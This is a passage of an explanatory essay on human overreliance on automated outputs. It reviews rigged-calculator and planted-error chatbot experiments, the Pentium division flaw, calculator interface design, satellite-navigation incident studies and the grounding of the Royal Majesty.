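More numerate students were also more likely to become suspicious. Each extra point on a 28-question test of probability, fractions, algebra and similar topics raised the odds of suspicion by 13% to 27%, depending on the study. But more numerate students were no less likely to use the calculator, even for −9 × −7, and only three of the 482 students never used it.

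Students who became suspicious on one question went on using the calculator as much as everyone else. Algorithm aversion would predict that they would use it less. They may have blamed their own typing or reasoned that an occasionally faulty calculator was still better than long division.

### What the experiment cannot show

The Conversation pointed out that students who were fooled faced no consequences, and suggested that they might have been more careful with a tax form or a loan application. To try to address this objection, the researchers in Study 3 told students that 12 people drawn by lot from the top 15% of performers would each receive a $5 gift card. The mean score on the numeracy test was higher than before (16.6 compared with 14.4), but suspicion was not significantly higher than in Study 2.

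This is a weak test of whether stakes matter, because the prizes totaled $60 for 122 students, an average of 49 cents each. The higher scores may also be partly due to the change in students, since the earlier average includes students from the other university. The study shows that a small prize for doing well does not make people doubt a calculator. This is perhaps not surprising, since nothing about the prize suggested that the calculator might be wrong.

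Students also had good reason to trust the calculator. In the checking rule, p was one in three for the questions in Study 1, but nobody had told the students this, and their past experience with calculators would have led them to put it close to zero. Not checking was a sensible habit, and the experimenters designed the study so that it would fail. The experiment therefore measures how well people catch an error they have no reason to expect. Each student saw at most four wrong answers, so they had little chance to show whether they would adapt to a calculator that was often wrong.

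The cover story, that the software was in pilot testing, gave these students slightly more reason for doubt than somebody using an ordinary calculator would have, because such software often has bugs. Most of them still noticed nothing in Study 1.

### When people already have another answer

The method of rigging a calculator to give wrong answers comes from research on teaching mathematics. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes a 1980 study that used it, by Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt. They gave a 55-question test to more than 1,200 students and some adults to find people who were good at estimating, then had these people make estimates and check them on the rigged calculator. The good estimators usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed that their own estimate was wrong. In 1998, Glasgow and Reys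 studied how much authority college students give calculators, and LaCour and colleagues cite that study as another successful use of a rigged calculator with highly numerate people.

This result is in some ways more worrying than the later one. Many of the students in 2019 probably had no other number in mind when they read the display, but the good estimators in the earlier study had their own estimates, which were evidence against the calculator's answer. Since estimates are approximate, it makes sense to prefer the calculator when the two numbers are close, but much less so when the gap is too big for rounding to explain.

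In *What to Trust*, McCulloch, Kenney and Keene surveyed 111 calculus students at four American high schools. The students imagined solving a problem by hand and getting a different answer on a graphing calculator, then wrote which answer they would trust and why. Their own answer came from a full written solution, which is stronger evidence than an estimate. Sixty chose the calculator, 39 their own work and 12 neither. The choice had no significant association with gender, the teacher's rating of the student's ability or the student's comfort with using the calculator.

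Students on both sides gave much the same reason, that people make careless mistakes. Those who trusted the calculator thought they had probably slipped on paper, while those who trusted their own work thought they had probably pressed the wrong key. One of the latter admitted to "finger-calculator problems", usually a missing bracket or a misplaced decimal point. A few students blamed the calculator itself, but one of these complained that it goes wrong when the equation "isn't entered properly".

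Either choice can be right, depending on the student. Suppose that someone gets 10% of problems wrong by hand and mistypes 3% of them, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. (These numbers are invented.) If her answers differ and only one is wrong, the chance that it is the written one is

(0.10 × 0.97) ÷ (0.10 × 0.97 + 0.90 × 0.03) ≈ 78%

A student who makes fewer mistakes with a calculator than on paper should lean towards the calculator's answer when the two differ. If she makes mistakes equally often with both, she has no reason to prefer either answer. Checking both is better still, and 43 of the 111 students mentioned doing this.

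Since these answers concerned an imaginary conflict, they show what students think they would do. The students were also not told whether the problem was homework or part of an exam, where they might have no time to look again.

### The Pentium division flaw

Thirteen of the students who would trust the calculator gave as a reason that calculators do not make mistakes. This is nearly true. The best-known exception became public in late 1994, when owners of computers with Intel's new Pentium processor learned that it sometimes got division wrong.

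On a flawed chip, 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 came out as 1.333739068902. The correct answer is 1.333820449136. The error starts at the fifth digit, and nothing about the wrong answer looks odd. Multiplying back exposes it, because

1.333739068902 × 3,145,727 ≈ 4,195,579

which is 256 less than the number that went in.

The Pentium divided numbers using a method similar to long division. It looked up each step of the answer in a table built into the chip, and five entries that should have held the number 2 held 0 instead. Intel blamed an error in the script that transferred the table to the chip's design. Most divisions never used the bad entries, so the chip could run for a long time without making a division error.

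Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the flaw while adding up the reciprocals of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. His results were inconsistent, and he spent months eliminating other explanations. Computers with older processors gave the right answer, which showed that the error came from the Pentium. He reported this to Intel in October 1994 and then wrote to other researchers, and the news spread over the internet. Tim Coe, an engineer at another chip company, worked out the pair of numbers above.

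Intel had already found the flaw in its own tests that summer, but had not told its customers. It now said the flaw affected about one in nine billion random divisions and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter it once in 27,000 years. It offered replacements only to customers who could show they needed them. IBM calculated that a heavy spreadsheet user might encounter an error every 24 days, and stopped shipping computers containing the chip.

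Intel and IBM disagreed about how often the same Pentium chip would give wrong answers in ordinary use. Intel assumed roughly a thousand divisions a day, whereas IBM assumed about four million and argued that the numbers people actually use trigger the flaw more often than random ones. Pentium owners had no practical way to settle the question. A few days before Christmas, Intel gave in and offered a free replacement to anyone who asked. It set aside $475 million to cover the costs.

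### How chip makers test arithmetic now

More ordinary testing might not have helped much. A billion random divisions would have had only about a 10% chance of hitting a flaw that affects one in nine billion. Testing every possible division is not feasible. In the standard format for precise calculations, a number has 52 binary digits that can vary, apart from its sign and scale, so there are about 2 × 10³¹ possible pairs to divide. At a billion divisions a second, testing them all would take some 600 trillion years.

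After 1994, chip makers increasingly used *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a design gives the right answer for every possible input. A computer constructs or checks the proof, because the designs are too complicated for a person to follow in full. Researchers had been developing the technique for years, but the cost of the Pentium flaw gave companies a reason to use it. AMD, Intel's main competitor, had specialists prove that the division program in its next processor was correct. Intel built up its own group, and by 2008, when it released the Core i7 processor, formal verification had become its main way of validating the part of the chip that carries out instructions. Its engineers stopped running the usual simulated tests on that part.

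In 1996, Manuel Blum and Hal Wasserman suggested instead that the computer check its results as it produces them, much as a person can check a division by multiplying back. This would also catch faults that a proof that the design is correct cannot rule out, such as a defect in one particular chip. Google engineers reported in 2021 that a few processor cores in every several thousand machines had such defects and silently gave wrong results.

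Someone who buys a calculator or a phone can't do any of this work and usually doesn't know it was done. She relies on engineers who tested the arithmetic and on other users who would have complained if it were wrong. This gives her good reason to trust the arithmetic, but the engineers could not test what she would type.

### Errors that enter through the keys

Of the 120 students in Study 1 whose calculator worked properly, three got the subtraction wrong and 16 got the division wrong. Some may have done the sums without the calculator, but none of the 120 typed the division in a second time. For someone using a calculator, p has to include the user's own mistakes, which are much more common than faults in the chip.

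In the later studies, LaCour and colleagues also asked students to simplify −5.25², this time with an unaltered calculator. By the usual convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is −27.5625. Only 16 of 242 students got it right. In Study 3, 87 of the 122 students typed 5.25 × 5.25, which is the right calculation, but 78 of them then gave a positive answer. Another 16 typed the wrong calculation, −5.25 × −5.25, for which the calculator correctly gave a positive answer.

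Machines differ in whether they square a number before or after applying a minus sign. Most scientific calculators give −27.5625 for −5.25², but Microsoft Excel gives 27.5625 for the formula =-5.25^2 because it applies the minus sign first.

In *Calculators are needlessly bad*, the computer scientist Thimbleby (2000) argues that designers deserve much of the blame for such errors. He examined the Casio fx-83W, which his 11-year-old daughter's school had recommended. It had 51 buttons, at least 11 modes and a 54-page guide. Entering 2 + 4 and pressing equals gives 6, but pressing percent instead gives 150, presumably because 6 is 150% of 4. The percent key is the equals key pressed after SHIFT, so one extra press changes the answer from 6 to 150. The display still shows "2+4" above the answer, without the percent sign. For 2 + 4%, many simpler calculators add 4% of 2 to 2, which gives 2.08.

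Modes can cause similar trouble. The sine of 30 is 0.5 if the calculator is working in degrees and about −0.99 if it is working in radians, and on the Casio a tiny "D" was the only sign that it was set to degrees. Returning it to normal calculations in degrees took seven key presses. Switching it off and on did not reset it, and if the user left out one of the digits in the sequence, the next press of the MODE key had no effect and the calculator gave no warning.

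Thimbleby analysed the calculator's design without testing any users, so his work does not show how often people are misled. The model is also more than 25 years old. But he found similar problems in other calculators and in other manufacturers' products. The chips in his examples did exactly what their makers intended, so formal verification would not have removed these problems.

Many input errors are easy to catch. *Estimation techniques for arithmetic* describes someone who adds up ten prices, each below $1, and gets $110.40. The total has to be under $10, so the answer is wrong, perhaps because the person entered two of the prices without their decimal points. CSIRO Double Helix's *Do you trust your calculator too much*, an article for young readers, points out that the last digits are enough to reject 60 as the answer to 1994 − 1942, because 4 minus 2 is 2 and the answer has to end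 in 2.

Each of these checks misses some errors. Somebody who types 1932 instead of 1942 will get 62, which passes the last-digit test. A rough estimate might catch that, because the answer should be close to 50. But an estimate won't help a student who thinks −5.25² is positive, because she will expect the wrong sign that the calculator shows.

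## Experiments with chatbots that give wrong answers

A chatbot can explain its wrong answer, unlike a rigged calculator, which only shows a wrong number. The explanation may make the answer more convincing, but it also gives the user something to check. Several research teams have tested what people do with such answers by secretly controlling which ones are wrong.

### Puzzles with an optional chatbot

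In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) report three experiments in which a total of 1,372 people each tried to solve seven short puzzles. The puzzles came from a test designed to tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

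In the first experiment, 359 people attempted puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone, while the other 238 could open a chat window beside each puzzle and ask GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, always with a short explanation. Nobody had to open the chat or accept its answers.

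People with access to the chatbot opened the chat for slightly more than half of the puzzles. They solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, counting the puzzles for which they never opened the chat. People who worked alone solved 45.8%. Access raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 14 when it was wrong (15 in the abstract).

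When half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, people with access to it still solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, more than people without it. By the same arithmetic as for Skitka's flight task, access would help on balance as long as the chatbot was wrong on fewer than about 64 puzzles in 100. The limit is this high because people get more than half of these tricky puzzles wrong on their own, so the chatbot's wrong answers can't lower their scores by much.

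Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. They rated their confidence in their answers at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 among those who worked alone, though their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident than those who got fewer.

### What the 73% and the 80% refer to

In the first experiment, people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer followed it 79.8% of the time. Across all the experiments, including a small online repeat of the first, people followed the wrong answer 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but gave a different wrong answer 7.1% of the time.

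Both headline figures exclude the puzzles for which people left the chat closed. With those puzzles included, people in the first experiment followed a wrong answer on about 42% of the puzzles where the chatbot was set to give one (52.8% × 79.8%).

The chatbot also did not cause all of these errors, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of by themselves. A rough estimate of its effect is possible. A wrong answer can only have misled people who opened the chat, so the whole 14-point drop in accuracy must come from the 52.8% of puzzles for which they did. On those puzzles, the drop was about 27 points. People followed the wrong answer about 80 times in 100, so in roughly a third of these cases they would otherwise have solved the puzzle. In the other two-thirds they would probably have got it wrong anyway. (This assumes that merely having a chat window on the screen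 did not change how people worked when they left it closed.)

Shaw and Nave count every wrong answer that people followed as cognitive surrender, and every successful rejection as cognitive offloading. But a person's final answer does not show how much they thought about it. Someone who worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, got 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered, as would someone who copied the answer without reading the question. The 73% is therefore best read as the share of wrong answers that people followed, which may be well above the share they adopted without thinking.

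Shaw and Nave say that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice. A person who solves 46% of such puzzles alone and believes that the chatbot solves 90% should usually follow it, and the participants had no reason to suspect that it had hidden instructions to give wrong answers. But the wrong answers were easy to check. Checking 10 cents against the bat-and-ball puzzle, for example, takes a few seconds.

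People who reported more trust in AI followed more of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test followed fewer. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their trust ratings may partly reflect how well the chatbot seemed to have done.

### Time limits, payment and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 people had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. When they opened the chat, they followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6% for people with unlimited time, so the limit made little difference to how often people rejected a wrong answer. It had more effect on what they answered instead. In the pooled results, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer usually gave another wrong one.

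The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested payment and feedback together. About half received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% for the others. They also followed more of its right answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%. A general increase in suspicion would not explain this improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

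The table shows the share of puzzles people solved. In the third experiment, the figures without a chatbot come from a single puzzle per person.

| Group | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

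Payment and feedback raised accuracy by 22 points even among people who had no chatbot. Much of the improvement may have come from people working harder on the puzzles, or learning that the obvious answer was often wrong. Payment and feedback did not reduce the harm from the chatbot's wrong answers, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points among people without them and about 19 points among people with them, although this difference could easily be due to chance. Because people with payment and feedback could solve more puzzles alone, a chatbot that was wrong half the time no longer helped them overall.

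In the rigged-calculator study, by contrast, students had no feedback on how often the calculator was wrong, and a small prize did not make them significantly more suspicious. The checking rule suggests why payment might work better with feedback. For someone who values her time at $18 an hour, 20 cents is worth 40 seconds. If she thinks the chatbot is wrong one time in 20, a perfect check is worth only two seconds of her time. Once feedback has shown her that it is wrong about half the time, the same check is worth 20 seconds.

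Other explanations are possible. Shaw and Nave paid for every correct answer, while the calculator students could win a gift card only if they were in the top 15%. Chatbots, unlike calculators, are also known for making mistakes. Finally, a person can have an answer in mind before asking a chatbot about a puzzle, but few people work out a long division before using a calculator. Researchers would have to test payment and feedback separately to find out which was responsible, and Shaw and Nave did not do this.

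### Who looks things up

Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help, so they could check an answer only by thinking about it. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) let their 199 participants look things up, and had them install a browser extension that recorded which pages they opened. Each participant answered six factual multiple-choice questions. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, including links to its sources, and a button that opened a web search. For each person, the chatbot was right on three questions and wrong on three.

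Most people either checked everything or checked nothing. Eighty-two people opened at least one web page other than an AI tool for each of the six questions, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one for some questions but not others. Whether the chatbot's answer was right made no detectable difference to whether people checked it. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had edited the right and wrong answers to have a similar structure.

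When asked afterwards how they had decided, 115 of the 199 said they checked under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Only about half as many varied their browsing from question to question, though someone who checked only suspicious answers would have checked all six if they all seemed suspicious.

People were more likely to check an answer if they had little trust in chatbots or thought the question was too hard for one. Their sense of what was too hard helped them reject wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones and slightly lowered their accuracy overall.

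People who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, probably because the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading search results. One question asked which animals other than primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer is bottlenose dolphins, in a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many websites wrongly call the elephants the first. A person who checked the chatbot's answer of "Asian elephants" could easily find a page that agreed with it, but that page would not be an independent check, because the chatbot's answer came from the same kind of source.

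One answer in the researchers' key is debatable. The question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, and they counted 2009 as correct and 2000 as wrong. According to their appendix, 2000 would have been correct without the word "basic". Few participants got this question right.

Yazan and colleagues recommend consulting a second AI tool because people who did so were more accurate. But these people were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted AI tools more than usual. The kind of person who uses several tools may therefore be more accurate anyway, and using a second one may not help anybody else.

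Half of the 199 participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which began with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than people with the neutral version, although their accuracy was not significantly lower. Only seven of the 199 mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining how they had decided.

Many people dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew it was recording them and may have checked more than they would at home.

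### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

If people cannot tell which answers need checking, a chatbot could show them where its output is least certain. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They gave 192 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all the participants were graduates, and none had a medical job. Everybody saw the same eight answers from a language model, four right and four wrong, and could follow the links in an answer or search the web.

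A quarter of the participants saw the answers with no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a single percentage for the whole answer. The third group saw the answer broken down into a diagram that linked the main claim to arguments for and against it, with a percentage for each. The last group saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shades for words the model had given a lower probability.

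People with the diagram searched the web for 33.9% of the questions the AI got wrong and 15.7% of those it got right. People who saw no sign of uncertainty did not search significantly more for wrong answers than for right ones. Overall, they searched for 34.2% of the questions, compared with 24.7% for people with the diagram. The diagram apparently made people search much less when the answer was right, but hardly changed how often they searched when it was wrong.

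That would be useful if it saved effort without causing errors, but the time people took did not differ significantly. Accuracy was about the same, at 64.6% with the diagram and 65.7% without any sign of uncertainty. The diagram reduced the share of questions for which people clicked on a link from 55.7% to 31.8%. Villavicencio and colleagues worry that people treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. The percentages in the diagram came from the model itself, and language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a diagram could discourage people from checking just when they need to.

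The shaded words instead raised the share of questions on which people agreed with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, and did not make people check more. One problem with shading is that a word's probability is not the probability that a claim is true. A model may give a word a low probability only because several synonyms would have fitted equally well. The single percentage made people slightly less confident in their own answers, but did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI or how accurate they were.

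None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Even with no display, people agreed with about half of the wrong answers, as they would have by tossing a coin. One participant said they had checked carefully and felt very confident, but got only half of the questions right. On questions this hard, laypeople who searched the web detected wrong answers so rarely that persuading people to search more would not have helped much.

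### Warnings, sources and explanations

Many people use chatbots on the website of an airline, a hospital or an employer, where they may reasonably assume that the organisation has checked the chatbot's answers. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the evidence on how people treat such answers. They found very few direct studies, so most of their evidence comes from search tools, quizzes and simulated advice. They also point out that organisations which warn customers about errors often advertise the same chatbot as reliable, which may cancel out the warning.

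The review separates doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. So when a measure reduces reliance on wrong answers, it is often unclear whether people checked more or just became less willing to accept any answer.

A general warning is the simplest measure, but it seems to do very little. In a randomised trial cited by Blanchard and colleagues, the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much medical students followed its advice on diagnoses. In another study, telling people that AI was an unreliable source lowered their general trust in it, but its false claims influenced them as much as before. Similarly, in Skitka's experiments, instructions to check had no measurable effect, and only telling people about the specific errors helped.

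More specific information looks more promising than a general warning. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail helped people catch its errors in three kinds of task. In the checking rule, these descriptions give people a separate value of p for each kind of output, so they can focus their checking where errors are likely. A general warning raises p a little for every output, including answers that are almost certainly right.

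In a 2025 controlled experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when it cited sources, but relied more on its answers, both right and wrong, when it explained its reasoning. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation only makes it feel complete. When an explanation contained a visible inconsistency, people relied less on the wrong answer.

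The main drawback of these measures is that people may also reject good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic problems and numerical estimates. They tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at deciding when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after a bad decision.

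Payment with feedback is the clearest exception, since it made people reject more wrong answers and fewer right ones. But it is also the hardest measure to use outside a laboratory, because it requires telling users immediately whether an answer was right, and a chatbot that could do that would not have given them a wrong answer.

### What planted errors can and cannot show

In all the new experiments described here, about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Real chatbots make far fewer mistakes on questions like these. Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that other researchers had recorded chatbots getting wrong, but found that current models answered most of them correctly, so they wrote five of their six questions themselves.

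The experiments exaggerate how often people are harmed. If the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment had been wrong on one puzzle in 20, and people had treated its answers in the same way, they would have solved about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% without it. They would have followed a wrong answer on only about two puzzles in 100.

The experiments may underestimate the share of errors that people accept, if the low-prevalence effect applies to chatbots too. Feedback would also take longer to work when errors are rare. A person who asks six questions of a chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 has about a 74% chance of seeing no errors, in which case she would learn nothing about what its errors look like.

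When errors are rare, rejecting good advice becomes the bigger problem. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, even the people who received payment and feedback rejected 7.8% of the right answers they saw. If 5 answers in 100 were wrong, people who behaved the same way would accept about three wrong answers and reject about seven right ones. They would probably reject fewer right answers as they learned that the chatbot was usually right.

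One large trial planted no errors in the chatbots' answers. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong with a patient in a written scenario, and what kind of care to seek. Some had help from one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would. Blanchard and colleagues report that the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people without them. Wrong answers from the models cannot account for most of that gap, because the models could identify conditions that people using them often left out of their answers.

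## What incident reports show about following satellite navigation

A calculator's answer depends on the arithmetic and on what the user typed. A satellite navigation instruction such as "turn left" depends on five parts of the system, some of which drivers can check much more easily than others.

| Part | What it contributes | What a driver can check by looking out |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the vehicle is | Street names and landmarks, less easily at night |
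| Map geometry | Where the roads run | Whether there is a road at the next turn |
| Road attributes | Surface, width, bridge heights, who may use the road | Signs, and the stretch of road in view |
| Routing | The choice of roads | Very little |
| Instructions | Words and arrows for each turn | Whether they fit the junction ahead |

A driver can see that the road is gravel, but not that it turns to mud in 30 kilometres. The driver also can't see the roads that the software rejected.

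### A collection of 158 incidents

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, studied incidents in which satellite navigation went badly wrong. They asked police forces and safety agencies in the United States and Germany but found no official record of such incidents, so they searched English-language news since 2010 and found 408 relevant articles. Removing opinion columns and duplicates left 158, each about a different incident. Two researchers with degrees in both geography and computer science classified the incidents, leaving a category blank when the article lacked the necessary information.

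The incidents included 90 crashes and 31 cases of people getting stranded. Another 25 were long detours. In one, skiers heading for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away. In seven cases people drove on the wrong side of the road, and in five they trespassed. Fifty-two people died in 44 incidents (the paper also gives 45), and 23 more incidents caused serious injuries.

Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, so the 52 deaths can't be read as a count of people killed by wrong directions. In five of those 21 incidents, the driver was using a feature that had little to do with following the route. One driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map, which shows the danger of handling a screen while driving but not whether the route was right.

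The coders could tell whether the driver was local in 63% of incidents, and 78% of those drivers were not local. One woman who drove into a swamp explained, "I don't know the area at all, so I just thought it was okay". Drivers away from home may well be at greater risk because they are less able to recognize a wrong instruction. But Lin and colleagues acknowledge that these drivers also use navigation more, and without knowing how much more, we can't tell how far the 78% reflects extra risk.

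The types of crash are better evidence that navigation contributed. Single-vehicle collisions made up 57% of the crashes, compared with 15% in a representative sample of American police reports. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42%, compared with less than 2%. These are the crashes one would expect when a vehicle is on a road that is too narrow for it or has too little headroom. But some of the difference must come from news outlets being more likely to report a lorry stuck under a bridge than a minor collision.

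### The right position on the wrong road

The coders could identify a technical cause for 120 of the incidents. In 64 of these (53%), information about the road was missing or wrong. Thirty of the 64 involved physical features such as surface or width, 17 involved the clearance under a bridge, and the other 17 included unmarked closures and ferry lines that the map treated as roads. Poor instructions caused 18 incidents, and unsuitable or unexplained route preferences caused another 18. The system had the wrong destination in 15, and a road or other feature was missing from the map or in the wrong place in only five.

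Inaccurate positioning did not appear as a cause, although an earlier study of everyday driving had found that it annoyed people. On this evidence, the satellites and receivers worked, and drivers got into trouble because of map data that nobody had tested to the same standard. Lin and colleagues suggest that map companies were adding roads faster than the information needed to drive on them safely. Drivers could easily miss the difference between accurate positioning and reliable map data, because seeing their position tracked correctly all day told them nothing about the surface of a track 40 km ahead.

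News stories may undercount positioning errors, because a journalist can easily report that a road was unpaved but would hardly ever find out that a receiver was 20 metres off. Lin and colleagues also suspect that *map matching* contributed to a few incidents. This technique moves the displayed position to the nearest road to hide small errors in the satellite signal. In three incidents, people drove along railway tracks that ran beside a road. Their screens probably showed them on the road, so checking the screen would have falsely reassured them.

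In one of the stranding cases, a British couple and their children followed their navigation system onto an unsealed road in the Australian outback, thinking it was a significant shortcut. Torrential rain had turned the road to mud, and they were stuck for four days. They were on a real road and could see that it was unsealed, but a shortcut through the outback would look like that, so what they saw did not contradict their belief about the route.

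A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option, which included a road that got little maintenance. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. The route may really have been the shortest, but the couple also needed to know its drawbacks, which the device did not show.

### What the news reports leave out

The study cannot show how often following satellite navigation leads to a serious incident, because it leaves out the many trips that went well and nobody knows how many serious incidents went unreported. Newspapers prefer fatal accidents, which probably inflates the share of incidents that were fatal. But a driver who dies alone cannot explain that he was following directions, so some deaths will be missing too. Five English-speaking countries produced 97% of the articles. Drivers also have a motive to blame the device. One man blamed his navigation system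 after police caught him driving the wrong way along an Australian highway, where he had covered more than 10 km.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million people made one trip a week with navigation during the roughly seven years the articles cover. That is about 36 billion trips. Even if a hundred times as many people died as the articles record, there would have been one death for every seven million trips, including deaths from distraction.

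The more useful comparison is with driving without satellite navigation, when people would get lost more often and read paper maps at the wheel. Lin and colleagues think the technology has probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help, but they do not estimate how many. According to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026), losing satellite positioning and timing would cost the United Kingdom an estimated £1.4 billion a day. That estimate covers far more than driving directions, so it is only a rough guide to what drivers gain.

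### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

News stories rarely explain why somebody kept believing a wrong output, but accident investigators can sometimes reconstruct this in detail, as they did for the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. On 10 June 1995 it was carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston when it ran aground near the island of Nantucket, 17 nautical miles (31 km) from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

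The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the error to a cable that came away from the GPS receiver's antenna about 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without a satellite signal, the receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which means estimating the ship's position from its last known one, using its heading and speed. The estimate didn't account for the wind and current, which were pushing the ship sideways at about half a knot. Over the next 33 hours, the error grew to 17 miles.

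The receiver chirped for one second when it switched from satellite positions to estimates. It then showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on a screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers worked. Nobody had connected the external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed it to read the mark, so the autopilot steered by the estimates as if they came from satellites.

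Most of the checks available to the officers kept confirming the GPS receiver's position. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and would sound an alarm if this differed from the receiver's by more than 200 metres. But both estimates now came from the same compass and speed readings, so they agreed however far the ship drifted. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required. They copied the coordinates from the receiver, so the chart matched the screen.

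The captain also asked his officers whether they had seen the buoys that marked the shipping lane. The second officer said he had seen the second buoy. He later admitted he had not seen it but had "checked the GPS and was on track". The captain took his answer as an eyewitness report, but it was based on the same GPS position the captain already had.

### Checks that share a source

A check is *not independent* if the fault it should catch also changes the thing used for comparison. Suppose the ship has drifted by a distance E. The receiver's position and the autopilot's estimate are then both wrong by E, so the difference between them is zero whatever E is. In the checking rule, d is zero for this fault, so the check cannot catch it. The check may even do harm, because each agreement makes people more confident.

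The same alarm worked well for other faults. The officers knew of a problem they called "chopping", when interference or an obstruction made the satellite position unreliable. The map then jumped around on the radar screen, and the alarm usually went off. After about three years of this, they had learned to expect an alarm when the GPS had trouble, so when it stayed silent they had some reason to think that all was well. They made an omission error because this fault did not set off the alarm.

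The ship had an independent source of position, a Loran-C receiver that used radio stations on land, and it was correct where the ship ran aground. The chief officer testified that he had compared the Loran-C and satellite positions at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. This is hard to believe, because the ship had been drifting for more than a day by then and must have been well over ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two. The depth alarm was also independent, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for harbour, instead of the usual three metres. At three metres it might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

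People can also misread independent evidence when they use the output to interpret it. The chief officer saw an object on the radar about when and where he expected the first buoy, but the setting sun kept him from seeing it directly. It was probably a different buoy, one marking a wreck 15 miles from the buoy he expected. He could not identify the buoy from a radar echo, so he relied on the GPS position.

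The second officer had stronger warnings. His lookouts reported red lights that should not have been visible from the shipping lane, and later blue and white water straight ahead. He acknowledged both reports but took no action. This is closer to the strong form of automation bias than anything in Skitka's experiments, although he may not have understood what the lights meant.

The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on the automation, as well as the cruise line's training and the design of the equipment. It said the officers were "sailing the map display". The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in supervising a system that never failed. In *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to the manufacturer, the NTSB asked for systems that compare several independent position receivers and alert the crew when they disagree. *On Your Watch*, a study of the grounding,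 argues that automating a ship's bridge can create new ways to fail as well as remove old ones, and that designers should make automated systems better "teamplayers".

### Recent wrong routes

Incidents since the 2017 study look similar. In November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about the app in the summer of 2026, according to *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026). In February 2026, an Amazon delivery driver in England followed directions onto the Broomway, a tidal path across mud flats that people should walk only with a guide. Mint's *Wrong turn?* reports that the driver abandoned the van as the tide rose and escaped unhurt.

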